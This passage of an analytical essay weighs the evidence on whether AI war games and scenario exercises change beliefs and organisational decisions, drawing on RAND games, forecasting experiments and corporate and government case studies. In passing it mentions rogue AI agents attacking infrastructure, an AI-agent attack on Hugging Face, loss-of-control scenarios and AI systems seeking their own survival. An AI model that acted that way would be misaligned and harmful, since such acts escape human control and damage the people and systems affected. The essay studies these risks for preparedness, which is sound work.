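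He accepts that planning for emergencies is important and that some researchers are making war games more systematic. But he objects that a company can use an exercise as marketing, by telling Congress a frightening story that makes the company's preferred policy look necessary. He adds that such appeals to fear often backfire.

This is a good reason to ask who paid for an exercise and who benefits from its conclusions. The same question applies to donors. Some of those who fund RAND's AI exercises have long supported work on catastrophic AI risk, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. The argument is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because a company can have a selfish motive for describing a real threat, and Iran's poor results with cyberattacks are weak evidence about attacks by AI agents. AI agents have now attacked Hugging Face, which makes RAND's scenario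 less far-fetched than it would have seemed in 2025, though the attack did far less damage than the one in the scenario.

One way to tell whether an exercise was a rehearsal or a sales pitch is to look at what the organiser does afterwards. If a company finds that it can't shut down a model quickly, then fixes the problem and tells regulators, it is better prepared than it was before. If the only result is a briefing for Congress, Lawson's suspicion is reasonable.

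### What a game can show

A single game can reveal a gap in a plan. Suppose real officials play themselves in an exercise about a dangerous model, and two departments each assume that the other has the power to order a shutdown. The confusion exists in the real government, however unlikely the scenario, and a lawyer can check the next morning which department, if either, has that power. The game might also show that nobody in the room knows whom to call at an AI company at night, and the organisers don't need to repeat it to establish that this is a problem.

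Surprising moves are useful for a similar reason. If a player gets around a treaty by moving research to a country that hasn't signed it, the drafters can consider closing the gap without knowing how likely the move is, as long as it is possible outside the game. A subject expert should check that it is, because a facilitator under time pressure may allow a move that wouldn't work in reality.

Games are much worse at providing probabilities. If 30 of 43 games ended in a race, a standard calculation would put the underlying rate between about 56 and 83 percent, but only for these kinds of players under these rules. More games would narrow the range without making the rules more realistic. Avin himself says in his survey of methods for exploring AI's future that no tool can reliably predict it.

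Games also don't show how particular leaders would behave. Players face no real consequences for risking war. RAND tells participants to represent the interests of their assigned office, but doesn't ask them to imitate anyone who has held it. That is a sensible way to find out what an office would need, but the results are not a forecast of what the current president's advisers would recommend.

Rich Girven of RAND describes its exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than they can understand it. The exercises can provide such evidence, at least about the kinds of people who take part, if note-takers record what players did as well as what they said they wanted. Experiments on judgement are needed to find out whether players keep any new beliefs afterwards. Most research on how rehearsals affect real emergencies comes from pandemics and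 other disasters.

### Who plays China

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the designers' views influence Intelligence Rising and that the game portrays China poorly. This is a serious weakness in a game about international competition. If Western players think China will never keep an agreement, they will play China that way, and the American team will learn that agreements with China fail, which confirms what the players already believed.

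The format of the other exercises can hide the problem. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, every player advises the American president, and China appears only as a suspect or a possible partner. In the congressional game, China is the attacker. Players can practise an American response this way, but they have little reason to think about how Chinese officials would see the same events. Those officials might well suspect the United States if they discovered rogue agents in Chinese power stations.

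Hiring experts on China to play the Chinese team would help, though they don't know what China's leaders would do in an unprecedented crisis either. A cheaper remedy is to run the game twice with different briefings for the Chinese team. In one, China is mainly concerned with catching up, and in the other it is mainly afraid of losing control of AI. If an agreement collapses under both briefings, its terms are probably at fault. If it survives under only one, the American team has learned that what it most needs to find out is which of these concerns China actually has.

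### Language models as players

Intelligence Rising's facilitators took four years to run 43 games. Language models can play hundreds in a day, and researchers can change one rule at a time while keeping the rest the same. Language models can also make exercises available to people who would never get to take part in one. One free prototype, for example, lets a single person practise responding to election misinformation.

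The main drawback is that models may not behave like the people they stand in for. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models control eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

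In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed in their individual actions. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the members agreed far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

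These models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at staying in character. But the lack of disagreement would be a particular problem for exercises about AI, because much of their value comes from finding out that two departments want different things. Using several models might not solve this, since Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers. A model also can't reveal that a real official doesn't have a phone number they need or thinks another department is in charge.

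Models are better suited to testing the game before people play it. Designers could run Intelligence Rising 500 times with theft set to succeed 8 percent of the time, and another 500 times at 58 percent. If the teams raced just as often in both sets, the designers would not need to worry about that rule. If the teams raced much more at 58 percent, the facilitator would know to tell the human players that their game would depend partly on a guessed number.

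## Do scenarios change what people believe?

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three experiments, all with students, on whether scenarios change managers' judgement (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). So they ran their own at three American transport agencies, where company owners, transport executives and government planners were advising on what to build over the next 30 years. The subject was freight, but officials and outside experts working on AI policy also have to make slow, costly decisions about a future they can't predict.

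### Three workshops about freight

A few days before each workshop, the experts said in an online survey whether the agency should make each investment, such as a highway or a rail line, and how sure they were. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario at random, with a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners in each. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what the region would need, and voted with poker chips on which investments would be useful or wasteful. The experts then answered the survey again, compared results with the groups that had other scenarios, and answered it a third time.

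By the end of the day, the experts at a state transport department had changed 55.1 percent of 343 judgements, and those at an ocean port had changed 69.5 percent of 285. Average confidence at the port stayed at 81 percent because some experts became surer and others less sure.

These percentages probably overstate how many minds the scenarios changed. Moving from "highly certain" to "somewhat certain" counted as a change, and the port's survey had seven levels of confidence while the state department's had four, so people at the port had more ways to change. There was also no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. People often answer the same question slightly differently a few days later, so some of the changes would have happened anyway. Overall opinion shifted much less. At the state department, support for the investments fell from 80 to 73 percent of judgements.

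The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the port's experts had worked on a single scenario, 47 percent of the judgements they changed had become more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63 percent for investments the group considered useful in its scenario and 31 percent for those it considered wasteful. Random inconsistency wouldn't produce that pattern. But the discussion may have persuaded people as much as the scenario did, because the group decided by vote which investments counted as useful.

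It is less clear that the experts should have changed their minds in this way. Scenarios were assigned at random, so being given one was no evidence that it was likely. An expert had good reason to rate a rail line higher if she discovered a use for it that she had never considered. But if she rated it higher because she had spent the morning on a scenario with many trains, she was letting random assignment influence a 30-year decision. The British government's stress test also gives each group its own scenario, so its organisers should ask for final recommendations only after the groups have compared results.

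Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed only about 36 percent of their judgements after working on one scenario, while those at the state department who began less confident changed almost 70 percent. Part of the difference comes from the confidence scale, since someone at the top of it can't become more confident. But the difference may also mean that an AI exercise will have the least effect on officials already certain that progress will be fast or slow.

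At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. After they had considered several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed the agency to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent. The share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that scenarios nudge people towards flexible options. That is plausible, but the experts could see in the survey how flexible each strategy was, and after a day spent discussing uncertainty they could easily guess which answer seemed wise. Flexibility can also be a disadvantage, because a government that keeps its options open on AI may put off preparations that take years.

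### Confidence and accuracy

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results about how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993, Schoemaker published tests of how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their forecasts. According to Phadnis and colleagues, his subjects were MBA students forecasting things like profit margins and market share, and their ranges widened, which suggests that they became less confident.

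In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, although conflicting scenarios are supposed to correct overconfidence.

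Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their topics. The two experiments also measured different things. A confidence rating records how sure a person feels, while a range records how far they think the outcome could vary. Kuhn and Sniezek treated these separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty, though conflicting scenarios didn't lower their confidence. Someone who has read two vivid stories about Chicago could give a wider range and feel surer that it is right. The range matters more for preparedness, because it determines which outcomes a plan has to cover.

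Kuhn and Sniezek couldn't check whether reading scenarios had made people's forecasts more accurate, because the 50 years haven't passed yet. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) avoided this problem in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* by using simulated data. They gave 68 business students charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the following week's demand. They had made each chart by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. They randomly assigned some students to also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

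| Group | Average error in units |
|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Charts and extreme scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The scenarios made the forecasts worse and did not reduce overconfidence. Of the 408 estimates of how much demand varied, 402 were too low. Goodwin and colleagues think the students matched the scenarios to the latest point on the chart and so mistook random movements for trends. If demand had just risen, students would think the best case was coming true and dismiss the worst case.

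People who follow AI could easily make the same mistake, treating an impressive new model as the start of a take-off and a disappointing one as the start of a plateau. But the experiment was an unusually unfavorable test of scenarios, because the charts contained only noise and no story about the product could have helped. In AI, a jump in what models can do often is the start of a real trend. The experiment shows that scenarios can make a forecast worse, but not that they usually do.

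Reading one scenario can also change how people judge the implications of another. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people predicted product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a given scenario came true, and their predictions depended on whether they had also seen an opposing scenario. This shouldn't happen, because what an economic crash would do to sales doesn't depend on whether someone has also imagined a boom. In an AI stress test, a policy might therefore look worse in Take-Off to people who had just read Augmented Growth. Organisers could check for this by giving some groups the scenarios in a different order.

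### Framing and decision style

Meissner and Wulf reported a more encouraging result in 2013. As Phadnis and colleagues describe it, students who used scenarios showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may prefer a retraining scheme that "saves 90 of 100 jobs" to one that "loses 10 of 100". Reducing this bias would be valuable in AI policy, where companies and campaigners describe the same technology in very different terms. The students also said that their decisions were better, but that is much weaker evidence, because people have reason to think well of decisions they have put effort into.

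Thomas Chermack, who developed his own version of scenario planning, has studied whether scenario planning changes how people make decisions in general. For *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), Bodin, Chermack and Coons surveyed 170 participants before and after scenario projects that used Chermack's method, along with 44 people who didn't take part. The survey asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I rely upon my instincts".

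| Style | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent on others' advice | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

These changes are very large for a questionnaire meant to measure lifelong habits. They are probably better evidence of how people talk after a workshop than of how they decide. Scenario workshops encourage people to imagine, discuss and distrust a single logical answer, and afterwards the participants described themselves in those terms. The comparison group also differed from the participants at the start, especially on the rational scale, because the researchers chose its members for their willingness to fill in the surveys.

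Bodin and colleagues replicated an earlier study by Chermack and Nimon and found a similar result. They acknowledge that self-reports are less reliable than observed behaviour, but still present the shift from rational to intuitive decisions as a benefit. That is questionable, because one statement on the rational scale is about double-checking sources. An AI official who became less inclined to check sources after an exercise would be worse prepared.

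### Why a detailed story seems likely

A scenario can also mislead people by being a good story. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, but people often judge it to be higher, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

At a 1982 conference in Istanbul, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of events in 1983, and they published the results the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The second estimate should have been lower, because it excluded any suspension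 without an invasion. The forecasters seem to have judged how well an invasion would explain a suspension, rather than how likely the two events were together.

This proves that the two estimates were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. The group that read only about the suspension may have failed to think of Poland, in which case the story reminded the other group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios to judge how probable it is.

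The more steps a story has, the less likely it is to happen as told, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. An AI scenario with ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. For the whole scenario to have a 50 percent chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 percent. A vivid month-by-month account like AI 2027 has far more than ten steps.

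A critic can misuse this arithmetic, though, because the 11 percent is only the chance of that particular path, and many other paths might lead to the same ending. If a scenario ends with a government losing control of an AI system, the probability of losing control may be much higher than the probability of the scenario's exact sequence of steps.

People make fewer mistakes about combined events when asked for counts instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question, even though the second group is part of the first. When asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 percent made the mistake, and this dropped to 11 percent when they also had to estimate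 how many of the men were over 55. A facilitator could copy this by asking officials to imagine 100 ways the next five years might go, then estimate in how many AI causes a major disaster, and in how many of those governments then agree on a treaty.

### Futures that add up to 158 percent

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested whether scenario exercises would make the experts less overconfident. Econlib (2006), an economics website, summarises the results from his book. Experts imagined detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

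Each future had become easier to picture, so each seemed more likely, and the experts overlooked that only one of them could happen. Their forecasts also became less accurate because they had raised the probabilities of events that didn't occur. The effect was worst for "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, when they worked on their own specialty, even though foxes are normally the better forecasters. A reluctance to take odd possibilities seriously protected "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory.

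Dividing every estimate by 1.58 corrects the inconsistency by bringing the total back to 100 percent, so a future rated at 30 percent drops to 19 percent. This works only if the futures can't overlap, so it doesn't work for the British AI scenarios. An organiser could instead ask about separate ranges of one quantity, such as the length of software task AI will be able to finish in 2030, and check the total before and after the exercise. Even after rescaling, a future that someone described more vividly than the rest will have too large a share.

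The same exercise might not make people less accurate about AI. Canada stayed together, so drawing attention to dramatic change was bound to make forecasts about Canada worse. Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred by expecting too little, so a workshop that made rapid progress seem more likely might have improved them. But scenario exercises seem to increase the probability people assign to whatever the scenarios describe. An equally vivid session on stagnation would have made the same people's forecasts worse, so any gain in accuracy would have depended on which futures the organisers chose.

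Schoemaker argues that this weakness can be useful because scenario planning uses one set of biases, including the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. People who are too sure of a single future may need an exaggerated sense of the alternatives to reconsider it. This could work if the two errors were about the same size, but in Tetlock's experiment the experts' estimates were already reasonably consistent and the exercise overcorrected.

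### Pairing scenarios with forecasting questions

Tetlock later proposed keeping scenarios and adding a check on them. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue that scenarios cover too much of the future to guide a decision, while forecasts cover too little. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Forecasts are also narrow, and a policymaker can't learn from a forecast about one skirmish whether China will threaten American interests over decades.

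Their solution is to write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. For a RAND scenario called "Triumphant China", set in 2050, they suggest asking whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. If the forecasts for a whole cluster start to rise, policymakers have a reason to adjust their strategy before any of the events happens.

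A simplified AI example shows how this works. Suppose a planner considers two futures, fast progress and slow progress, and thinks they are equally likely. She finds a question that would be answered "yes" in 80 percent of fast futures and 20 percent of slow ones. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, the probability of a "yes" is:

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

At even odds this gives 50 percent. If good forecasters then raise their estimate to 62 percent, the planner can work backwards to find that *p* is now 70 percent. If the answer turns out to be "yes", *p* rises to 80 percent.

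Scoblic and Tetlock also want the questions in a cluster to be varied. Three independent questions like the one above, all answered "yes", would raise the odds of fast progress to 64 to 1, or a probability of more than 98 percent. But if all three were about coding tests, they would tend to have the same answer, and the planner would learn little more than from one. People planning for AI are especially likely to make this mistake because many available measures track the same few abilities.

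The method still depends on someone's judgement that "yes" is four times as likely in a fast future. If that ratio is wrong, precise forecasts will produce a precise but misleading result. But writing the ratio down lets a critic dispute it, which is difficult with a general impression that a scenario is "coming true".

RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into drivers of change, then into signals, and turn the signals into questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most valuable to a decision. As forecasts change, the team feeds them back into the scenarios, and it re-examines its assumptions when an answer is unexpected. One of their examples is a map of questions about how AI will develop now that companies sell agents as desktop products. In *Aligning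 Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) similarly recommend that American intelligence analysts supplement scenario planning with forecasting.

These proposals are sensible, but they aren't evidence that combining scenarios with forecasting questions works. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who used both with people who used only one. The combination could fail in practice because scenario writers lose interest in updating their scenarios, or because officials remember the story but forget the numbers.

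### Experiments closer to AI

Few experiments have tested scenarios about AI itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each one of four readings. The readings were a vivid account of the near future from the essay *Situational Awareness*, an argument about AI safety by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a more general warning about technology by Bill Joy, and an ordinary news article about AI as a baseline. The experts rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading.

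Field's study allows a comparison between a story and an argument, which most studies of scenarios don't. But with fewer than 30 people per reading, only a large difference would show up reliably. The main findings concern what the experts already believed. For example, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned.

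A before-and-after survey at Harvard suggests that people who are new to the subject are the easiest to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

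The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People chose from seven broad ranges, so a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the other 54 didn't change theirs. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

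Confidence also rose, most of all among the people who had known little. After about an hour, newcomers were more worried and surer of their opinion, much like the people in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment who had read a single scenario. The event was a talk rather than a scenario exercise, and the study had no control group. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its starting estimate of 50 percent was ten times the median that AI researchers had given in 2023, although the two surveys worded the question differently. Some people may have felt they ought to report being persuaded, especially since the speaker was also running the survey.

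AI can also write the scenarios. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. One experiment concerned satellites and the other science funding. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. People who used the system felt closer to the risk than people who wrote about an unrelated topic, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. They also felt closer to it than people who read a scenario written by an expert, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average user at about the 64th percentile of the expert scenario's readers.

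The difference between the two sets of figures suggests that the expert's scenario alone produced slightly more than half of the effect. Personalising a story adds a good deal, and AI can do it cheaply for thousands of people. This could help people care about slow dangers, such as a gradual loss of human influence. A company or government could use it just as effectively to exaggerate a danger, since a risk can feel close without being likely. *The As-If Machine* also notes that specific details made the scenarios vivid but gave people more to dispute.

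### How to test accuracy

These experiments give fairly good evidence that scenarios change what people believe, at least for the rest of the day, but almost no evidence that the new beliefs are more accurate. Tetlock found that accuracy fell, as did Goodwin and colleagues, who also cite a 1987 experiment in which scenarios made forecasters more confident without making them more accurate. For most AI scenarios, nobody has checked whether beliefs became more accurate, and nobody can check this for the biggest questions, such as whether 70 percent was a better estimate of the risk of extinction than 50 percent.

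Organisers could still test accuracy on smaller questions. They could randomly assign some participants to an AI scenario exercise and others to a briefing of the same length with the same facts but no story. Both groups would then estimate the probability that each of about 30 events would happen within a year, such as a new export restriction or a model reaching a certain score. Organisers could mark the answers with the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 70 percent to an event that happened would score 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09, and lower is better. Asking the questions again three months later would show whether any change had lasted, which Phadnis and colleagues identified as an open question in 2014.

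The test would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Sixteen per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the damage Goodwin and colleagues measured, which was about one standard deviation. RAND has run hundreds of AI simulations with 10 to 16 people in each, so it could find enough participants, but it would need more than 175 per group because people in the same session influence one another.

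Scenario exercises might be worth running even if they don't make participants' forecasts more accurate. After a workshop, a health official might still see a 5 percent chance of losing access to American AI, but realise for the first time that her hospitals have no backup and that she needs to fix this.

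## Do organisations act on scenarios?

An official who leaves a workshop convinced that her hospitals need a backup for their American AI still has to persuade colleagues who weren't there, find the money and get someone to approve the plan. Advocates of scenario planning often cite a few well-known companies as proof that organisations take these steps. The strength of that evidence depends on what each company decided, when, and what it would have done without the scenarios.

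### Shell, UPS and a credit union

Shell's planners described a steep rise in oil prices before the 1973 embargo, but it is much less clear that Shell acted on the warning in time. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) say in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that the company ignored its first scenarios, from around 1970, although one anticipated the tripling of prices. A small group in London had developed them without involving enough senior leaders. Later scenarios had far more effect because senior leaders took more ownership of them, but Shell also had to train people and redesign its whole planning system.

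Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles on scenario planning and also conclude that Shell needed years and many attempts. Its planners made progress by asking line managers how they would react to each scenario and fitting the scenarios to their worries. Balarezo and Nielsen doubt that many other companies could copy this, because Shell put in so much money, data and staff time.

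It is hard to say what Shell would have done without its scenarios. Every large oil company faced the same price rise, and any that owned a lot of oil stood to gain, so Shell's later success is weak evidence that the scenarios helped. A fairer test would compare how quickly Shell and its rivals changed their orders for tankers and refineries once prices rose.

UPS is a clearer case, because the decision has a date. In 2001 the company bought Mail Boxes Etc., which gave it more than 3,500 shops in the United States. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, UPS managers had considered four scenarios, and one of them, a deregulated, globalised market called "Brave New World", convinced them to invest in retail. UPS might well have bought shops anyway, since its rival FedEx bought the copy-shop chain Kinko's in 2004. In that case the scenario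 brought the purchase forward by a few years, which could still have been worth a lot. But managers seem to have planned for one of the four futures instead of looking for an option that would work reasonably well in all of them.

The credit union did look for such an option. Its only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron, and its managers considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth. They reduced their dependence on the company, and the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. They didn't need to foresee the fraud or the bankruptcy to make a good decision. But a cautious auditor could have given them the same advice without scenarios, because depending on one company is an obvious risk for a lender.

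People retell these cases because they ended well. A credit union that spent money loosening its ties to a company that then thrived probably wouldn't be written about. Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe failures that they know first-hand. Managers at an American transport company had lively discussions about electric trucks, but were reluctant to show their scenarios to top executives because the stories might look like fiction. At a city water utility, operational managers didn't know what to do with the scenarios the planners gave them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

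They also describe a chemical company, which they call Alchemy, that tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios around 2011 and prioritised projects that suited several of them. By mid-2014 those projects had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario. This is better evidence than the famous cases because somebody checked the results three years later. But projects that suit many futures may also be easier to carry out, so the use of scenarios may not fully explain their success.

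### Do companies that plan this way perform better?

Researchers have compared companies because single cases can't show whether scenario planning improves business performance. Phelps and colleagues (2001) studied water suppliers and IT consultancies in Britain and found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital. Balarezo and Nielsen call the result tenuous because the sample was small, the study did not control for many other factors, and scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures.

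The direction of cause is also unclear. A profitable company can afford a planning department, so success may lead to scenario planning rather than result from it. A generous regulator may also explain a water company's good year, because most British water suppliers are regional monopolies whose prices a regulator sets. The only other study of performance that Balarezo and Nielsen found relied on interviews with managers at nine companies, who were judging their own work.

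Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, dealt with some of these problems by waiting seven years. In 2008 they surveyed 83 large European companies about how they gathered information about the future, interpreted it and acted on it. They scored each company from 1 to 4 on these practices and on how much foresight it needed, based on how complex and volatile its market was. A company that scored 2 but needed a 4 was classed as "in danger", one that matched its needs as "vigilant", and one that exceeded them as "neurotic".

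Only 36 percent of the companies were vigilant in 2008, meaning that their foresight matched their needs. By 2015, vigilant companies made up 63 percent of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24 percent of the least profitable fifth. Their profitability averaged 16 percent, compared with an industry average of 12 percent. Neurotic companies, which did more foresight than they needed, performed about as badly as those one level short of what they needed, so more foresight wasn't always better.

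Rohrbeck and Kum have a good answer to the objection that successful companies simply plan more. In 2008 the most profitable companies in their sample were, on average, less prepared than the least profitable ones. But companies that have done unusually badly tend to recover somewhat whatever they do, and the vigilant companies were more likely to start near the bottom, so some of their rise after 2008 may have been ordinary recovery. However, recovery alone would normally take a company back towards the average, and wouldn't explain why so many vigilant companies ended up at the top.

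The 63 percent is also only ten companies, and Rohrbeck and Kum counted any difference above 15 percent as significant instead of using a statistical test. They couldn't find profit figures for 13 of the original 83 companies, which may include companies that failed or were taken over. Scenario analysis was only one of many practices they asked about. Their study gives moderate support to paying attention to the future, and much weaker support to using scenarios to do it.

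### Governments

Governments have no measure like the profits a company can at least check, and often no single person who wants the scenarios. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), researched by Robert Lempert and three colleagues at RAND Europe, covers 52 pieces of work on how organisations use scenarios. It found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that advocates claim, and no study that checked whether organisations that used scenarios to choose robust strategies later performed better.

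The research they reviewed suggests that scenarios often lead to more analysis. For example, scientists and officials have mostly used climate scenarios as inputs for further modelling. Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro similarly found in 2009 that governments used scenarios mainly to set agendas and frame debates, and much less to choose or carry out policies. Volkery managed the agency's review and Ribeiro guided its publication, so the two findings aren't independent. Setting an agenda is useful because a government can't decide on a problem that nobody has raised, but it doesn't mean that a decision has changed.

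Governments can force companies to produce scenarios, but the results have been disappointing. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some could point to concrete changes in their investments, business models or risk management. Chermack and colleagues advocate scenario planning, which makes this admission more credible. The Financial Reporting Council's *Scenario Analysis in Corporate Reporting* identifies disclosure rules and investors' expectations as the main reasons companies do climate scenario analysis. A law requiring AI companies to publish scenarios would probably have the same weakness unless it also required them to say what they had changed as a result.

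Sometimes scenarios affect an organisation later, even after its leaders have rejected them. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios for it. In one, the centre linked NASA with private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006, senior leaders rejected the scenarios, partly because they thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote their own versions based on NASA's traditional role. Yet over the following years the centre formed alliances with industry and created the post of Chief Technologist.

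The researcher who led the study of this episode had worked at NASA for more than 30 years, and so could notice influences that no document records but could also overestimate them. In 2006 NASA began paying private companies to develop cargo spacecraft, so the centre would have had to work with them even without the scenarios. The scenarios may have made that change easier to accept.

### The Coast Guard's long experiment

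The U.S. Coast Guard began using scenarios in 1998 to link its strategy more closely to its decisions. The programme, now called Evergreen, was still running in August 2025, when *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) reported that the programme had published new work on subjects including space, Antarctica and the seabed.

In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, J. Peter Scoblic studied the programme's first 23 years. He concluded that repeated exercises had given leaders a way to think about the future, which led them to think about it more and affected what they did in the present. Even sceptics in the service thought the exercises, which cost little, had value. Scoblic found that foresight work at other American agencies only occasionally affected policy. He proposes a national foresight office, so he has a reason to emphasise success.

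Several accounts connect Evergreen to particular priorities. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits it with the Coast Guard's greater emphasis on Arctic missions from 2005, after its scenarios suggested that melting ice would open new shipping routes. The Coast Guard says the programme made "maritime domain awareness", meaning knowledge of what is happening at sea, central to its strategy. Both priorities could have emerged without scenarios, because scientists were already measuring the loss of Arctic ice and, after September 11, 2001, any coast guard would have wanted to know more about approaching ships.

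A 2020 report from a RAND research centre, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2022), also provides direct evidence against a strong effect. It concluded that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning generally lacked obvious connections to any systematic foresight. This doesn't necessarily contradict Scoblic, because an admiral who has spent several days working through unfamiliar scenarios may make different choices for years without citing a scenario in any document. But neither outsiders nor a budget committee deciding whether to keep funding the exercises can verify that kind of influence.

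The Coast Guard later tied its scenario work more closely to a decision. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes two scenario games in January and March 2022 that were meant to inform the strategy of the Commandant, who heads the service. According to the Coast Guard, these games directly informed the strategy it published in 2022. Comparing drafts of the strategy from before and after the two games would show how much the games changed it. Four more games, from December 2022 to August 2023, explored the strategy.

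The Netherlands may have gone further in making scenarios routine. The PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) describes their use as relatively well established there, including in national water management. Scenarios suit water management because engineers must decide how high to build dykes that will stand for decades, and each scenario gives them a different water level to design for. AI scenarios rarely lead so directly to something a government can build.

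### Britain's AI scenarios

The British government has the best-known official set of AI scenarios, and its chief scientific adviser wants departments to use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six ways the Government Office for Science recommends that departments use them, such as choosing signposts and identifying actions that recur across scenarios.

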